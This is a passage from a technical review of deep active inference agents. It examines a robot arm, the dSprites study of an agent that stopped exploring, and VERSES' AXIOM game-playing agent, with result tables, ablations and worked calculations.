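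The paper acknowledges that the agent has no explicit expected free energy or separate term for information. It suggests that uncertainty about σ produces exploration indirectly, as if the agent were acting on randomly sampled beliefs. The detailed algorithm gives this suggestion little support, because it averages over σ with a formula instead of sampling it, and trains the policy on the estimated returns alone. The agent explores by adding random noise to its actions. A version with the action-variety term from the derivation did worse on the three tasks where Akgül and colleagues tried it.

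The gains therefore probably come from a better way of learning returns, one that came out of the active inference derivation but doesn't depend on it. They also aren't evidence about world models, because the agent can't predict what it will see next. If someone changed the reward, its return estimates would be out of date. Plan2Explore's world model has neither of these limits.

### A robot arm that compares 64 moves

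*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) kept both the world model and expected free energy, and made the calculation fast enough for a real robot. The robot arm had six joints, counting the gripper, and moved balls between a dish, a pot and a pan. When the pot's lid was closed, the camera couldn't show whether there was a ball inside.

The robot learned entirely from demonstrations. People steered it through pairs of moves and recorded five examples of each valid pair. There were eight types of move, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan. Each recording lasted 20 seconds, with five images per second.

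The system has three parts. The first is a world model with two kinds of hidden state. Fast states follow the latest image and joint movement, while slow states are meant to track the overall situation, such as where the balls are. Their speeds are set by a time constant, which is 4 for the fast states and 32 for the slow ones. In a network of this kind, a fast state moves about 1/4 of the way towards its new value at each step, and a slow state about 1/32. If the input changes and then stays the same for ten steps, a fast state completes 94% of the change and a slow state 27%. Training minimises the world model's variational free energy, with a separate term for each speed and an extra term that makes the slow states hold enough information to reconstruct the image.

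The second part, the action model, compresses 50 steps of joint movement into an "abstract action". It summarises the movement as a list of numbers, picks the nearest of eight stored codes, and then picks a second code for the difference that remains. Two choices among eight give 64 abstract actions. A decoder turns any of them back into 50 joint positions.

The third part, the abstract world model, takes the current state and an abstract action and directly predicts the slow state 50 steps later. Fujii and Murata trained it on sequences predicted by the full world model. To act, the robot predicts the result of each of the 64 abstract actions, computes its expected free energy and carries out the action with the lowest. Scoring all 64 takes 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when the full world model predicts each movement step by step.

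### Success rates and ablations

The experimenters showed the robot an image of the goal, and it had ten seconds to put the right object in the right place. They ran 140 trials with balls and 24 with the lid. The baseline was a diffusion policy, a common method for imitating demonstrations, trained to aim for a goal image. They also tested two other versions of their own system, one whose world model had only one speed and one that stepped through every movement without the abstract world model.

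| System | Red ball | Blue ball | Opening the lid | Closing the lid | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61% | 74% | 75% | 100% | 71% |
| One-speed world model | 41% | 51% | 75% | 58% | about 50% |
| No abstract world model | 40% | 21% | 83% | 67% | 37% |
| Diffusion policy | 19% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 24% |

Both parts of the architecture matter. The abstract world model saved time and also improved the success rate, which fell by almost half without it. This is probably because small errors build up over 50 predictions in a row, and Fujii and Murata found more inconsistent predictions in both reduced versions. The full system also made inconsistent predictions, and most of its failures came from relying on them. It once predicted two red balls in a scene with a single blue one, because it had not been trained on any demonstration of that move with the pot empty.

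No ablation removed the information term, so the success rates don't show whether expected free energy was any better than picking the move whose predicted image is closest to the goal. The one test of exploration suggests that the term was probably irrelevant to them. The score in this system is

G = γ × (squared distance from the goal image) − information gain,

where γ, the preference precision, is a number set by hand. With the lid closed, Fujii and Murata compared moving the blue ball to its goal with opening the lid to look inside.

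| γ | G for moving the ball | G for opening the lid | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 | Move the ball |
| 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 | Open the lid |

These figures imply information gains of roughly 4.7 and 6.3 nats, which at the higher setting are negligible beside the tens of thousands of points for distance. The robot explores only if someone sets γ below about 0.0015. Expected free energy therefore does not balance goals and information by itself here, which is its supposed advantage. Fujii and Murata acknowledge this, and add that they did not test whether looking into the pot helps the robot finish a task.

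The baseline could also have been stronger. A diffusion policy is a respectable method, but this one succeeded in only a quarter of trials. In an additional test on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, the two systems were nearly level, at 37.5% for the new system and 34.8% for the diffusion policy. The new system was far better with sliders and drawers but never switched the light bulb, which the diffusion policy did in 53% of trials. In the talk *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems*, Murata (2026) listed vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and instructions into movements, as the recent progress in the field. The study did not compare the new system with any of them, so nobody yet knows how it would fare. A comparison would have to allow for the far larger amount of data these models learn from.

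### Learned preferences and long delays

A goal image works when the experimenter can photograph the desired result. *R-AIF* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) considers robots whose goals vary and whose only reward is a signal of success. The agent cannot tell from that signal, or from a single goal image, whether an intermediate step was good.

Their agent learns its preferences, starting with a small set of successful demonstrations. It trains a second model to predict which states a successful attempt would pass through next. As the agent makes its own attempts, it sorts them into successes and failures and revises its preferences. This gives it a target for every step, like the shaped goals in the 3-by-3 grid, but without a designer having to specify them. The agent then trains its policy inside a Dreamer-style world model to minimise a version of expected free energy.

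Nguyen and colleagues report that the agent learned faster and more reliably than two earlier active inference agents and DreamerV3, a strong and recent baseline in 2024. But the agent's main new feature is its use of demonstrations and the dense guidance drawn from them, and that guidance could also serve as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison would test the free-energy objective only if DreamerV3 received the same guidance.

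Delays are another difficulty. In a factory, switching a machine on or off may have no visible effect for tens or hundreds of steps. *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (2025) points out that most active inference agents rely on accurate predictions of the next moment and on exhaustive planning, which becomes impractical over such periods. Its agent predicts the result of a whole stretch of time in one jump, much as the robot arm does. It also has a policy network that learns from the gradient of expected free energy. If a slightly different action would lower the expected free energy, training shifts the policy towards that action. The agent therefore doesn't have to compare plans while running.

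The test compared the agent with a DQN baseline in a simulated factory. DQN dates from the mid-2010s and has no world model, so a better score could come from the agent's long-range predictions as easily as from expected free energy. Adding a baseline with the same world model but an ordinary reward would help separate these two effects.

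## The dSprites test: an active inference agent that stopped exploring

The robot-arm experiments never removed the information term from expected free energy, so they could not show what it contributed. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison on a simple image task, using two agents built from the same networks. The agent that maximised reward learned the task. The other minimised expected free energy, which should have made it explore more, but it settled into repeating a single action. The likely cause is a formula that penalised gaining information instead of rewarding it.

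### Sorting shapes

dSprites is a set of simple images, each showing one square, ellipse or heart. Fountas, Sajid and colleagues, in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020), turned it into a game. The agent moves the shape up, down, left or right, and should take squares to the bottom-left corner and the other shapes to the bottom-right. It receives a reward when the shape crosses the bottom edge. The reward is 1 at the correct corner, 0 in the middle and −1 at the wrong corner, with a straight line in between. In Champion and colleagues' version, the agent also receives −1 if it hasn't crossed the edge after 50 moves.

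The images show both the shape and its position, so the agent has little to discover about the current state. It mainly has to learn what its moves do and which corner gives a reward.

### Adding one part at a time

Champion and colleagues built their agent in stages, so that they could trace a failure to a particular part:

1. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a hidden state.
2. A hidden Markov model adds a transition network, which forecasts the next hidden state from the current one and the action.
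3. The final agent adds a critic, which predicts a score for each action, including discounted later scores.

The agents in the first two stages moved at random. The encoder, decoder and transition network trained by minimising variational free energy, which fell steadily at every stage. The critic's training could not change the encoder.

One version of the critic predicted −ψr, where r is the reward and ψ is a weight, normally 1. The other predicted expected free energy, which adds a divergence to −ψr. Lower scores are better in both cases. Champion and colleagues tried three rules for choosing actions: always taking the lowest-scoring action, sampling with softmax, which makes lower-scoring actions more probable, and ε-greedy, which takes a random action with a probability that shrinks during training and otherwise takes the lowest-scoring one.

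| Action rule | Critic predicts reward | Critic predicts expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Solved the task | Failed |
| Best action | Solved it, more slowly | Failed |
| Softmax | Failed | Failed |

Over 500,000 moves, random play scored about −7,000 and a DQN agent about 50,000, the equivalent of one full reward every ten moves. The DQN agent beat the reward-maximising agent in the 2023 version of the paper. In the 2024 version, Champion and colleagues used library implementations of DQN and two other model-free algorithms, and their own reward-maximising agent did better than all three with ε-greedy. The agent that minimised expected free energy failed in both versions.

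Softmax probably failed because the critic's scores were too close together. If two actions' scores differ by 0.2, softmax is only 22% more likely to pick the better one. The reward-maximising agent's softmax probabilities had an entropy of 1.24 to 1.38 nats, close to the 1.39 nats of a uniformly random choice among four actions.

In 2023, Champion and colleagues also tried adding a policy network. They ran 15 versions, combining five scores with three action rules. Fourteen crashed with numerical errors. The other, which maximised reward, did no better than random play.

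### An expert at moving down

The agent that minimised expected free energy chose "down" almost every time, and the entropy of its action probabilities quickly fell to zero. The reward-maximising agent kept choosing "left" and "right", which it needed to reach the corners.

To find out why, Champion and colleagues compared what the two agents' networks had learned. With the best-action rule, most layers were similar, but those that represent uncertainty differed. The researchers then fed 5,000 pairs of states and actions through each transition network. The reward-maximising agent made confident forecasts throughout, while the other agent did so only for "down".

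This suggests a feedback loop. The agent picks the action whose outcome it predicts best, collects more data about it and predicts it even better, while its forecasts for the other actions stay poor. It settled on "down" because that action earns the most when repeated. Always moving down takes the shape across the bottom edge and earns 0 on average, since shapes start equally often on either side. Repeating any other action uses up the 50 moves and earns −1.

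In another test, an agent maximised reward alone for 200,000 moves. The experimenters then added a fraction of the divergence to its score, and even 1% of the divergence sharply reduced the reward it collected.

Solving the task didn't guarantee a good world model either. In the 2023 version, the hidden Markov model trained on random moves predicted image sequences better than the successful reward-maximising agent. Champion and colleagues suggest that the reward-maximising agent's data lacked variety. But they judged the predictions by eye, and the 2024 version describes both agents' images as good.

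### How information became a penalty

In the small maze, expected free energy subtracted the information gain, so an informative action scored lower, which is better. Champion and colleagues start from an equivalent expression,

E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P(s|o)],

where Q(s|π) is the forecast of the hidden state under the plan π, and P(s|o) is the belief after seeing the observation o. The average pairs each state with an observation that it would produce. A good observation raises the probability of the true state, so the expression is negative.

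The agent can't easily compute P(s|o) for every possible future image. The formula therefore replaces it with the encoder's belief Q(s), which in practice comes from the single image that did arrive. The expression becomes

KL[Q(s|π) || Q(s)].

This divergence is never negative. The average still runs over all the states in the forecast, including ones the image has ruled out, but it no longer pairs each state with the images it would have produced. The penalty grows the more the image narrows down a vague forecast.

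Suppose a shape can end up in one of two places. For "down", the forecast gives the correct place a probability of 0.99, and the encoder gives it the same probability after seeing the image, so the image provides no information. For "left", which the agent has rarely tried, the forecast is 50–50. The encoder gives one place a probability of 0.99 after seeing the image, so the image provides 0.64 nats of information.

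The 2023 version tested five scores. In the table, P is the transition network's forecast, Q is the encoder's belief after it receives the image, and H is entropy. Both actions in the table have a reward of 0.

| Term added to −ψr | Down | Left | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL[P ‖ Q], the main version | 0 | 1.61 | Down |
| KL[Q ‖ P] | 0 | 0.64 | Down |
| H[P] − H[Q] | 0 | 0.64 | Down |
| H[Q] − H[P] | 0 | −0.64 | Left |
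| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Neither |

With the main version, "left" would need a reward above 1.61 to get the best score when ψ is 1, but rewards in the game never exceed 1. Only H[Q] − H[P] counts information as a benefit. The ε-greedy agent that used it crashed after about 270,000 moves, so the experiment never properly tested a score with the right sign. The crash is weak evidence against that score, since most of the agents with a policy network crashed too.

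Robust predictable control also uses KL[Q ‖ P] as a penalty, deliberately, to make agents predictable. But it starts with a tiny weight on the penalty, whereas Champion and colleagues applied it at full strength.

The real agents used Gaussian beliefs, which can make the penalty much larger. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1 and the encoder's belief has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, KL[P ‖ Q] is 47.2 nats for a single dimension of the hidden state, while entropy falls by only 2.3 nats. One per cent of 47.2 is 0.47, almost half the largest possible reward, which may be why such a small fraction of the penalty did so much harm.

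### When beliefs start from a different prior

Champion and colleagues offer another explanation, based on two calculations with small tables of probabilities. They reversed the sign of the original expression, so that a higher value should mean more information. When they made the observations less informative, the value fell towards zero, as it should. They then kept the observations vague and moved the prior used to compute P(s|o) away from the forecast. The value became strongly negative, which would mean that observing had destroyed information.

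A two-state example shows the problem. Suppose the forecast is 0.9 and 0.1, the prior is 0.1 and 0.9, and the observation is pure noise. The belief after the observation equals the prior, so the formula gives −1.76 nats, although the agent learned nothing from the observation. An agent that maximises this value favours plans whose forecasts match its prior.

The negative value appears only because the forecast and the updated belief start from different priors. If Bayes' rule updates the forecast itself, the expected information gain is never negative. The neural agent has a separate fault, which is that its formula penalises information even when the encoder's beliefs are accurate.

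### Is expected free energy at fault?

The experiment provides little evidence about the exact form of expected free energy, which made the maze agent read the cue. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) argues that the information term brings an agent closer to the best possible behaviour under uncertainty, and cites experiments in which the term led agents to explore more widely.

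The reward-maximising agent used the same networks, so they were not the main problem either. In the 2024 version, Champion and colleagues checked this by raising ψ, which makes the divergence matter less. They also tried a critic with more layers. The table shows performance with ε-greedy.

| Reward weight ψ | Reward only | Expected free energy | Reward only, deeper critic | Expected free energy, deeper critic |
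|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With the deeper critic and a large ψ, the agent that minimised expected free energy performed almost as well as the one that maximised reward, so it could solve the task when its information term had almost no influence. The original critic handled large rewards poorly with or without that term, so the architecture also had some effect.

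The printed equations may not match the program. In the 2024 version, the agent chooses the action with the lowest score, but the critic's training target uses the highest score available at the next step, as though the agent would then choose its worst action. In the 2023 version, the agent also chooses the action with the highest score, which would make a reward-maximising agent seek low rewards. Since that agent learned the task, the program probably used different signs from the text.

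That leaves the approximation as the best explanation, and it matters beyond this experiment because Champion and colleagues describe their starting formula as typical of deep active inference. They report that the formula for Beren Millidge's earlier agent, from *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (2019), also adds a divergence to the cost. That agent solved CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Keeping a pole upright also keeps it predictable, so a penalty on surprises may do little harm there.

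### An earlier success and later repairs

In 2020, Fountas and colleagues had already reported success on dSprites with agents that used information terms. These agents collected about as much reward as a reward-only baseline and visited more positions. They planned with tree search, and the information terms have the correct sign in the published formula.

Champion and colleagues found that the released program reverses the sign of the term for information about hidden states. It also deletes moves that cancel each other out, such as left followed by right, and doing so requires knowledge of the game. One of the original researchers told them that the released program was not the one used for the published experiments. The 2020 result is still the best evidence that an agent can solve this task with an information term, but we can't tell from the released program which sign produced it.

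No defender of expected free energy appears to have published a direct reply to the dSprites result, and no later neural agent appears to have solved the task with a clearly correct information term. Champion and colleagues wrote in 2024 that other definitions would probably behave better and that the right formulation was an open question.

Later work suggests several repairs. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) separates two quantities that the dSprites formula mixes together. The first is information gain, estimated from disagreement among several models. The second is how much useful information a forecast loses compared with a belief formed after seeing the image. If the forecast loses a lot, the transition model is poor, which in dSprites is a reason to try the action again.

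Furutanpey and Dustdar subtract information gain from the cost, as in the maze. They first considered estimating it from disagreement among networks that predict returns, but the networks converged until their disagreement was only about 10⁻⁷. They used counts instead, with a bonus proportional to

tanh²(1/√(N + 1)),

where N is the number of times the agent has tried an action in similar states. The bonus is 0.58 for an untried action and 0.01 after 99 tries, so it would push the dSprites agent away from "down". They tested it only on two small grids, where counting is much easier than with images.

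Even a correct estimate may not make an agent explore. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) discusses models in which states change linearly and all noise is Gaussian. Every action in these models has the same expected information gain, so the term can't affect the agent's choice. For example, if the forecast and the sensor noise both have a variance of 1, each action provides 0.35 nats wherever it leads. The paper makes the gain differ between actions by letting the sensor noise depend on the state. If one action leads to a place where the noise variance is 0.1, it provides 1.20 nats, and the agent has a reason to go there.

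## AXIOM: learning simple games in 10,000 steps

The dSprites agents stored what they had learned in neural networks, which need many small adjustments to take in a new fact. AXIOM, an agent from the company VERSES AI, builds its world model from simple statistical components and uses no neural networks. When none of the components explains an observation well, it adds a new one. The model therefore grows in response to surprise, but a task reward guides most of the agent's behaviour.

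*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, including Friston, 2025) tests an agent on ten simple video games, with 10,000 steps to learn each. The agent plans with a form of expected free energy, so the experiments also test whether information gain helps.

### One frame, four models

A mixture model treats data as coming from several components, each with its own probability distribution. For example, one bell curve might describe the pixels of a ball and another those of a paddle. AXIOM uses four mixture models, one each for objects, object types, interactions and motion.

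Suppose a frame shows a red ball just above a white paddle. Positions on the screen run from −1 to +1. The ball is at a height of −0.80 and falling by 0.05 per frame, and the paddle's centre is directly below it at −0.86. The table shows how each of the four models processes this invented frame.

| Model | Official name | Result for this frame | Most components allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Slot mixture model | One object at −0.80, another at −0.86 | 32 |
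| Types | Identity mixture model | A ball and a paddle | 32 |
| Interactions | Recurrent mixture model | The ball will bounce; the reward will be 0 | 5,000 |
| Motion | Transition mixture model | The ball will be at −0.75 and rising | 500 |

The object model receives 33,600 pixels, each described by its colour and position. It represents each object as a bell curve over these values and assigns each pixel to the object whose curve fits it best. For example, the red pixels go to the ball and the white ones to the paddle. AXIOM then describes each object with ten numbers that give its position, velocity, colour, size and time out of view.

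The type model groups objects by colour and size. All small red squares count as the same type, so whatever AXIOM learns about one of them applies to the others.

The interaction model takes as input the ball's type, position and velocity, the type and distance of the nearest object, and the agent's latest action. It finds the components that best match these inputs. If the ball has bounced off the paddle before, one of them will predict another bounce. The same components also predict the reward. If the ball is at the bottom of the screen with no paddle nearby, a different component might predict a penalty of 1.

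The motion model contains a set of linear formulas that all objects share. The formula for falling adds the velocity to the height, which would put the ball at −0.80 − 0.05 = −0.85. The formula for bouncing reverses the velocity first and gives −0.80 + 0.05 = −0.75. By switching between these simple formulas, the model can follow a ball round the whole screen. To predict further ahead, AXIOM feeds the predicted positions back into the interaction and motion models.

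### Surprise makes the model grow

AXIOM updates its beliefs and its components by minimising variational free energy, one frame at a time. For an existing component, this mostly means updating counts and averages. If a component has an average position of 0.50 after four observations and the fifth is at 0.60, a simple update moves the average to 0.52. AXIOM can then discard the frame. Neural agents such as DreamerV3 instead store their experience and train on it repeatedly.

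If an observation is too surprising under every existing component, AXIOM adds a component centred on it. In the interaction model, the limit is about 10 nats. For a single measurement and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an observation passes that limit when it is about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. Real components cover several measurements, so several moderate mismatches can together pass the limit.

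When the ball first bounces, the falling formula puts it at −0.85, but it appears at −0.75. AXIOM adds a bouncing formula, which it never revises, to the motion model, and adds a component to the interaction model that records the circumstances of the bounce. After this single bounce, AXIOM can predict the next one, as long as it happens in a similar place.

Unlike SMiRL's reward or a curiosity reward, AXIOM's growth rule changes the model and leaves the choice of action to the planner. This is closer to using surprise as a training loss, except that a large error adds a new component instead of slightly changing many parameters.

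However, the rule doesn't distinguish a new regularity from noise. A random event may be just as surprising as a first bounce, and AXIOM would add a component for it too. In a noisy world, the model could accumulate components for random events that never recur, though the test games have few such events.

### Merging what the model has learned

Even without noise, adding components this readily produces a model full of special cases. Bounces on the left and right of the screen may have separate components, and neither helps much with bounces in the middle. So every 500 frames, AXIOM tries to merge components of its interaction model. It selects up to 2,000 similar pairs, generates data from its own model, and tests how well a merged component would predict the reward and the next type of motion. It keeps a merger if variational free energy doesn't rise.

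Suppose the ball has reached the bottom of the screen once on the left and once on the right, with a penalty each time. Each component starts with an imaginary count of 1 for each of three rewards, −1, 0 and 1. After one penalty, its counts are 2, 1 and 1, so the probability of a penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Merging the two components adds their counts and subtracts one set of imaginary counts, leaving 3, 1 and 1, which raises the probability to 3/5, or 0.6. The merged bell curve also covers the space between the two places, so the agent now expects a penalty along the bottom of the screen, including where the ball has never landed.

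Heins and colleagues found that the number of active components fell sharply as AXIOM played Explode, a game about catching bombs. Merging components makes the model smaller and faster to run, but the main benefit is that the agent can generalise from a few events to places it hasn't visited.

### How AXIOM chooses its actions

At each step of the game, AXIOM simulates 512 plans of 32 actions, running each plan three times, for a total of 49,152 simulated steps. It then takes the first action of the highest-scoring plan and uses the top tenth of the plans to guide its search at the next step.

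The score adds up the predicted reward and the information gain, with later steps counting slightly less. The information gain is about the interaction model, and AXIOM measures it by how far the component counts would move. It shrinks with experience. Another event that matches one of two components provides 0.19 nats if each has a count of 1, but only 0.0025 nats if each has a count of 100.

AXIOM's motion formulas are linear, and in a linear model every action can be equally informative. AXIOM avoids this problem because its information term measures the agent's experience of different interactions, which varies between plans.

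The AXIOM paper gives the information term opposite signs in its equation for expected free energy and its planning algorithm. The equation, which appears in the main text and again in the appendix on planning, subtracts the information gain from the reward inside a quantity that the agent maximises, so information counts against a plan, as it did in dSprites. The algorithm, in the same appendix, adds the information gain with a weight of 0.1. For a plan with no reward and 2 nats of information, the equation gives an expected free energy of 2, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing because lower is better. The algorithm gives the same plan a score of 0.2, which should be better than 0.

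Another slip in the printed algorithm is that it calls this score expected free energy and keeps the plans with the lowest values, which would make the agent seek penalties. The program can't work that way, because AXIOM earns high rewards. In the experiments, AXIOM ran into more cars with the information term than without it, which suggests that the program counts information as a benefit.

AXIOM's designers chose the weight of 0.1, which makes 10 nats of information worth one point. In the small maze, supporters of expected free energy could at least argue that 1 was the natural weight. AXIOM's exploration bonus is instead tuned, much like those in ordinary reinforcement learning.

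AXIOM also receives the task reward throughout training and learns to predict it, so its scores can't show whether an agent could learn to play from surprise or curiosity alone.

### The Gameworld tests

Heins and colleagues built ten games for the study, with help from a large language model, and called the set Gameworld 10k. Most resemble familiar arcade games. Bounce, Impact and Cross are versions of Pong, Breakout and Freeway, respectively. In Gold, the player collects coins and avoids dogs, and in Hunt, the player moves between lanes to collect some items and dodge others. The player receives +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The limit of 10,000 steps is about 12 minutes of human play.

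The baselines were BBF, a model-free agent designed to learn from little experience, and DreamerV3. The experimenters ran each agent ten times on each game. The table shows the average total reward over the 10,000 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 |
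| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |

By the end of the experiment, AXIOM was collecting rewards steadily in Gold and Hunt, while neither baseline had learned much. Most of AXIOM's overall lead comes from Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt.

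In the results Heins and colleagues report, AXIOM's average score was below both baselines on Cross and Drive, although they write that it did as well as or better than both in every game. It trailed DreamerV3 on Cross and BBF on Drive by too much to put down to chance. On Aviate and Jump it tied with the better baseline.

The total includes points lost while learning, so it favours agents that learn quickly. For Gold and Hunt, the experimenters also gave the baselines ten times as many steps. On Gold, both baselines improved but levelled off below AXIOM. On Hunt, BBF eventually reached about AXIOM's level, but DreamerV3 made no measurable progress even after 100,000 steps. DreamerV3 has a strong record on harder games, so this result is odd and may mean that its settings didn't suit Hunt.

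### Size and speed

AXIOM's model had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game. BBF had 6.5 million and DreamerV3 420 million. Updating the model took AXIOM 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3.

Planning takes AXIOM much longer than learning, between 252 and 534 milliseconds per step depending on the number of plans. BBF has no planning stage, so it needs less time per step overall than AXIOM. DreamerV3 needs more, taking 823 milliseconds for the equivalent stage. Heins and colleagues say a full AXIOM run takes about half an hour on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, but their timings per step add up to between 45 and 92 minutes.

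The 12 minutes are therefore game time, not how long AXIOM takes to run. At normal speed, each step lasts about 72 milliseconds, and AXIOM can't keep up. Using fewer plans would make it faster, and the researchers found no significant loss of performance with 64 plans instead of 512. The instructions for the released code, VERSES's *AXIOM* (2025), suggest 16 plans of 16 actions for quick tests but warn of lower rewards.

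### Removing curiosity and merging

Heins and colleagues also tested AXIOM without the information term and without merging. In another version, they used a fixed, hand-tuned distance at which objects can affect each other, instead of having AXIOM learn it. The table gives results for six of the games and the average over all ten.

| Game | Full AXIOM | No information gain | No merging | Fixed distance |
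|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 165 | 234 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 231 |
| Average of all ten | 71 | 85 | 37 | 94 |

Without information gain, AXIOM's average was higher in eight of the ten games. Most of the differences are small, often within one standard deviation, but those on Cross and Drive are clear. Information gain helped substantially only on Bounce. Without it, AXIOM beat both baselines in nine games, including the two where the full version had fallen behind, so its advantage must come from something other than curiosity.

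The main reason is that many new events in these games are bad. A first collision with a car is informative, which gives the agent a reason to collide again, but every collision loses a point. The information term soon stops mattering. In Explode, it was the main influence on behaviour for only the first few hundred steps, after which predicted reward was.

In Cross, the player has to cross a road with eight lanes of traffic. The agent without information gain scored high because it stopped trying to cross after a few collisions and stayed at the bottom of the screen, where it lost few points. The full version of AXIOM lost far more points but learned about the traffic.

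Heins and colleagues expect information gain to matter more in games that are hard to explore. This is plausible, since they designed these games so that learning wouldn't depend on difficult exploration. The result shows only that the information-gain term isn't needed for fast learning in these games.

Merging made a much larger difference. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. In both games the player can move all over the screen, so an agent that can't generalise has to learn about every place separately.

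On Cross, merging made the agent play worse because it changed which events were informative. Moving up safely is much the same in any lane, so AXIOM merged these events into one familiar component. Collisions with cars of different colours kept separate components and stayed informative, so the agent sought collisions. Without merging, each part of the road had its own component, and the agent headed for places it had rarely visited, including the far side. Heins and colleagues report that this version became the best player of Cross.

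As in the dark-room example, the agent's behaviour depends on how finely its model divides experience. Heins and colleagues suggest that merging too early is harmful, but leave the best schedule open.

### What AXIOM knows before it starts

AXIOM begins each game with the strong assumption that the image consists of a few objects, each with one colour and a simple shape. It also assumes that objects move in straight lines until something, usually the nearest other object, changes their motion. The baselines have to learn all of this from pixels and rewards.

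The games fit these assumptions closely. *AXIOM*, a VERSES article about the system, lists the rules the designers followed. All objects are single-coloured shapes whose motion is piecewise linear. Objects interact only on contact or at a short distance, with at most one interaction per frame. Rewards arrive in the same step as the event that caused them. VERSES acknowledges that AXIOM's success "stems precisely from this alignment".

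The comparison with BBF and DreamerV3 therefore shows that correct assumptions let an agent learn from much less experience. It can't show how much AXIOM gains from Bayesian learning or from growing its model. A neural agent with the same knowledge of objects would be a better baseline for that. Heins and colleagues mention several object-based agents, including OC-STORM, which plans with a learned model, but they did not test any on the games.

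The fixed-distance version gives some idea of how much such knowledge helps. Adding one fact about each game, the distance at which objects interact, raised the average score from 71 to 94, a bigger improvement than came from removing the information term.

It is fair to build good assumptions into a model, since people also arrive at a new game knowing that objects persist and that balls bounce, and many real environments contain objects that mostly move smoothly. But AXIOM's assumptions are quite specific. It might split a striped ball into several objects, and a chain of three objects pushing one another would be hard to describe in terms of nearest neighbours.

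VERSES has proposed, for later work, a second layer that could group coloured parts into whole objects. Heins and colleagues say the main limitation is that the assumptions are designed by hand, and they hope future systems will infer them from data.

### Changing the colours halfway through

An explicit model also has the advantage that people can read and edit it. Heins and colleagues changed the shapes or colours of all the objects after 5,000 steps. AXIOM coped well with new shapes because its type model still recognised the objects. When the colours changed, AXIOM treated many objects as new types and often lost points for a while, then recovered as it learned how they behaved.

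The experimenters then set the type model to ignore colour and identify objects by shape. This removed the drop in performance in Explode but didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where good and bad objects can have the same shape. A similar edit to DreamerV3 would be difficult, since no particular parameter stands for an object's colour.

AXIOM was not unusually robust without this help. The baselines also coped with new shapes, and BBF seemed unaffected by new colours too. The researchers suspect BBF had learned too little by then for the change to do much harm.

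These tests, like the main ones, measure game scores. They don't directly measure how accurately AXIOM predicts future frames, or how well its model would work for a different task in the same game. AXIOM would be a good candidate for a test on a new task, because it could keep its model of motion while learning new rewards.

### Outside tests and the end of the project

*Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025) repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 on all ten games, again with ten runs each. The results closely match the original ones. AXIOM scored 209 on Hunt and 190 on Gold, against 3 and −18 for DreamerV3. DreamerV3 again beat AXIOM on Cross and Drive, and this time also on Impact, by 204 to 188. AXIOM took 2,902 steps on average to reach its final level of play.

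The timings also agree fairly well with the original study. AXIOM took 305 to 857 milliseconds per step, and DreamerV3 took close to a second or more.

The report is only partly independent, although it is labelled an independent validation. Deshpande and Chauhan work for the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics, while Agrawal works for VERSES. MarketBeat also lists a June 2025 company announcement that Soothsayer had become the first reseller of Genius, VERSES's commercial product. The report is good evidence that the program produces the published scores, but it used the same games, so it provides no new evidence of how AXIOM would do elsewhere.

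Atari games would be a natural next step, since other people designed them and many agents have published scores. VERSES says it built its own games partly because Atari games are hard to modify and have quirks. In Pong the ball periodically disappears, and in Kaboom! the penalty for missing bombs comes long after the mistake. These quirks break AXIOM's assumptions about objects and rewards, so Atari games would be a useful test of how much AXIOM depends on those assumptions.

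VERSES did report one early Atari result, in *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference*, for a related design that also tracked objects and described their motion in linear pieces. The agent played Pong almost perfectly after 10,000 steps. Its worst runs were competitive with IRIS, a neural agent with a world model, given the same amount of experience. VERSES described this as work in progress and noted that the results varied a lot between runs. No Atari scores for AXIOM itself appear to have followed.

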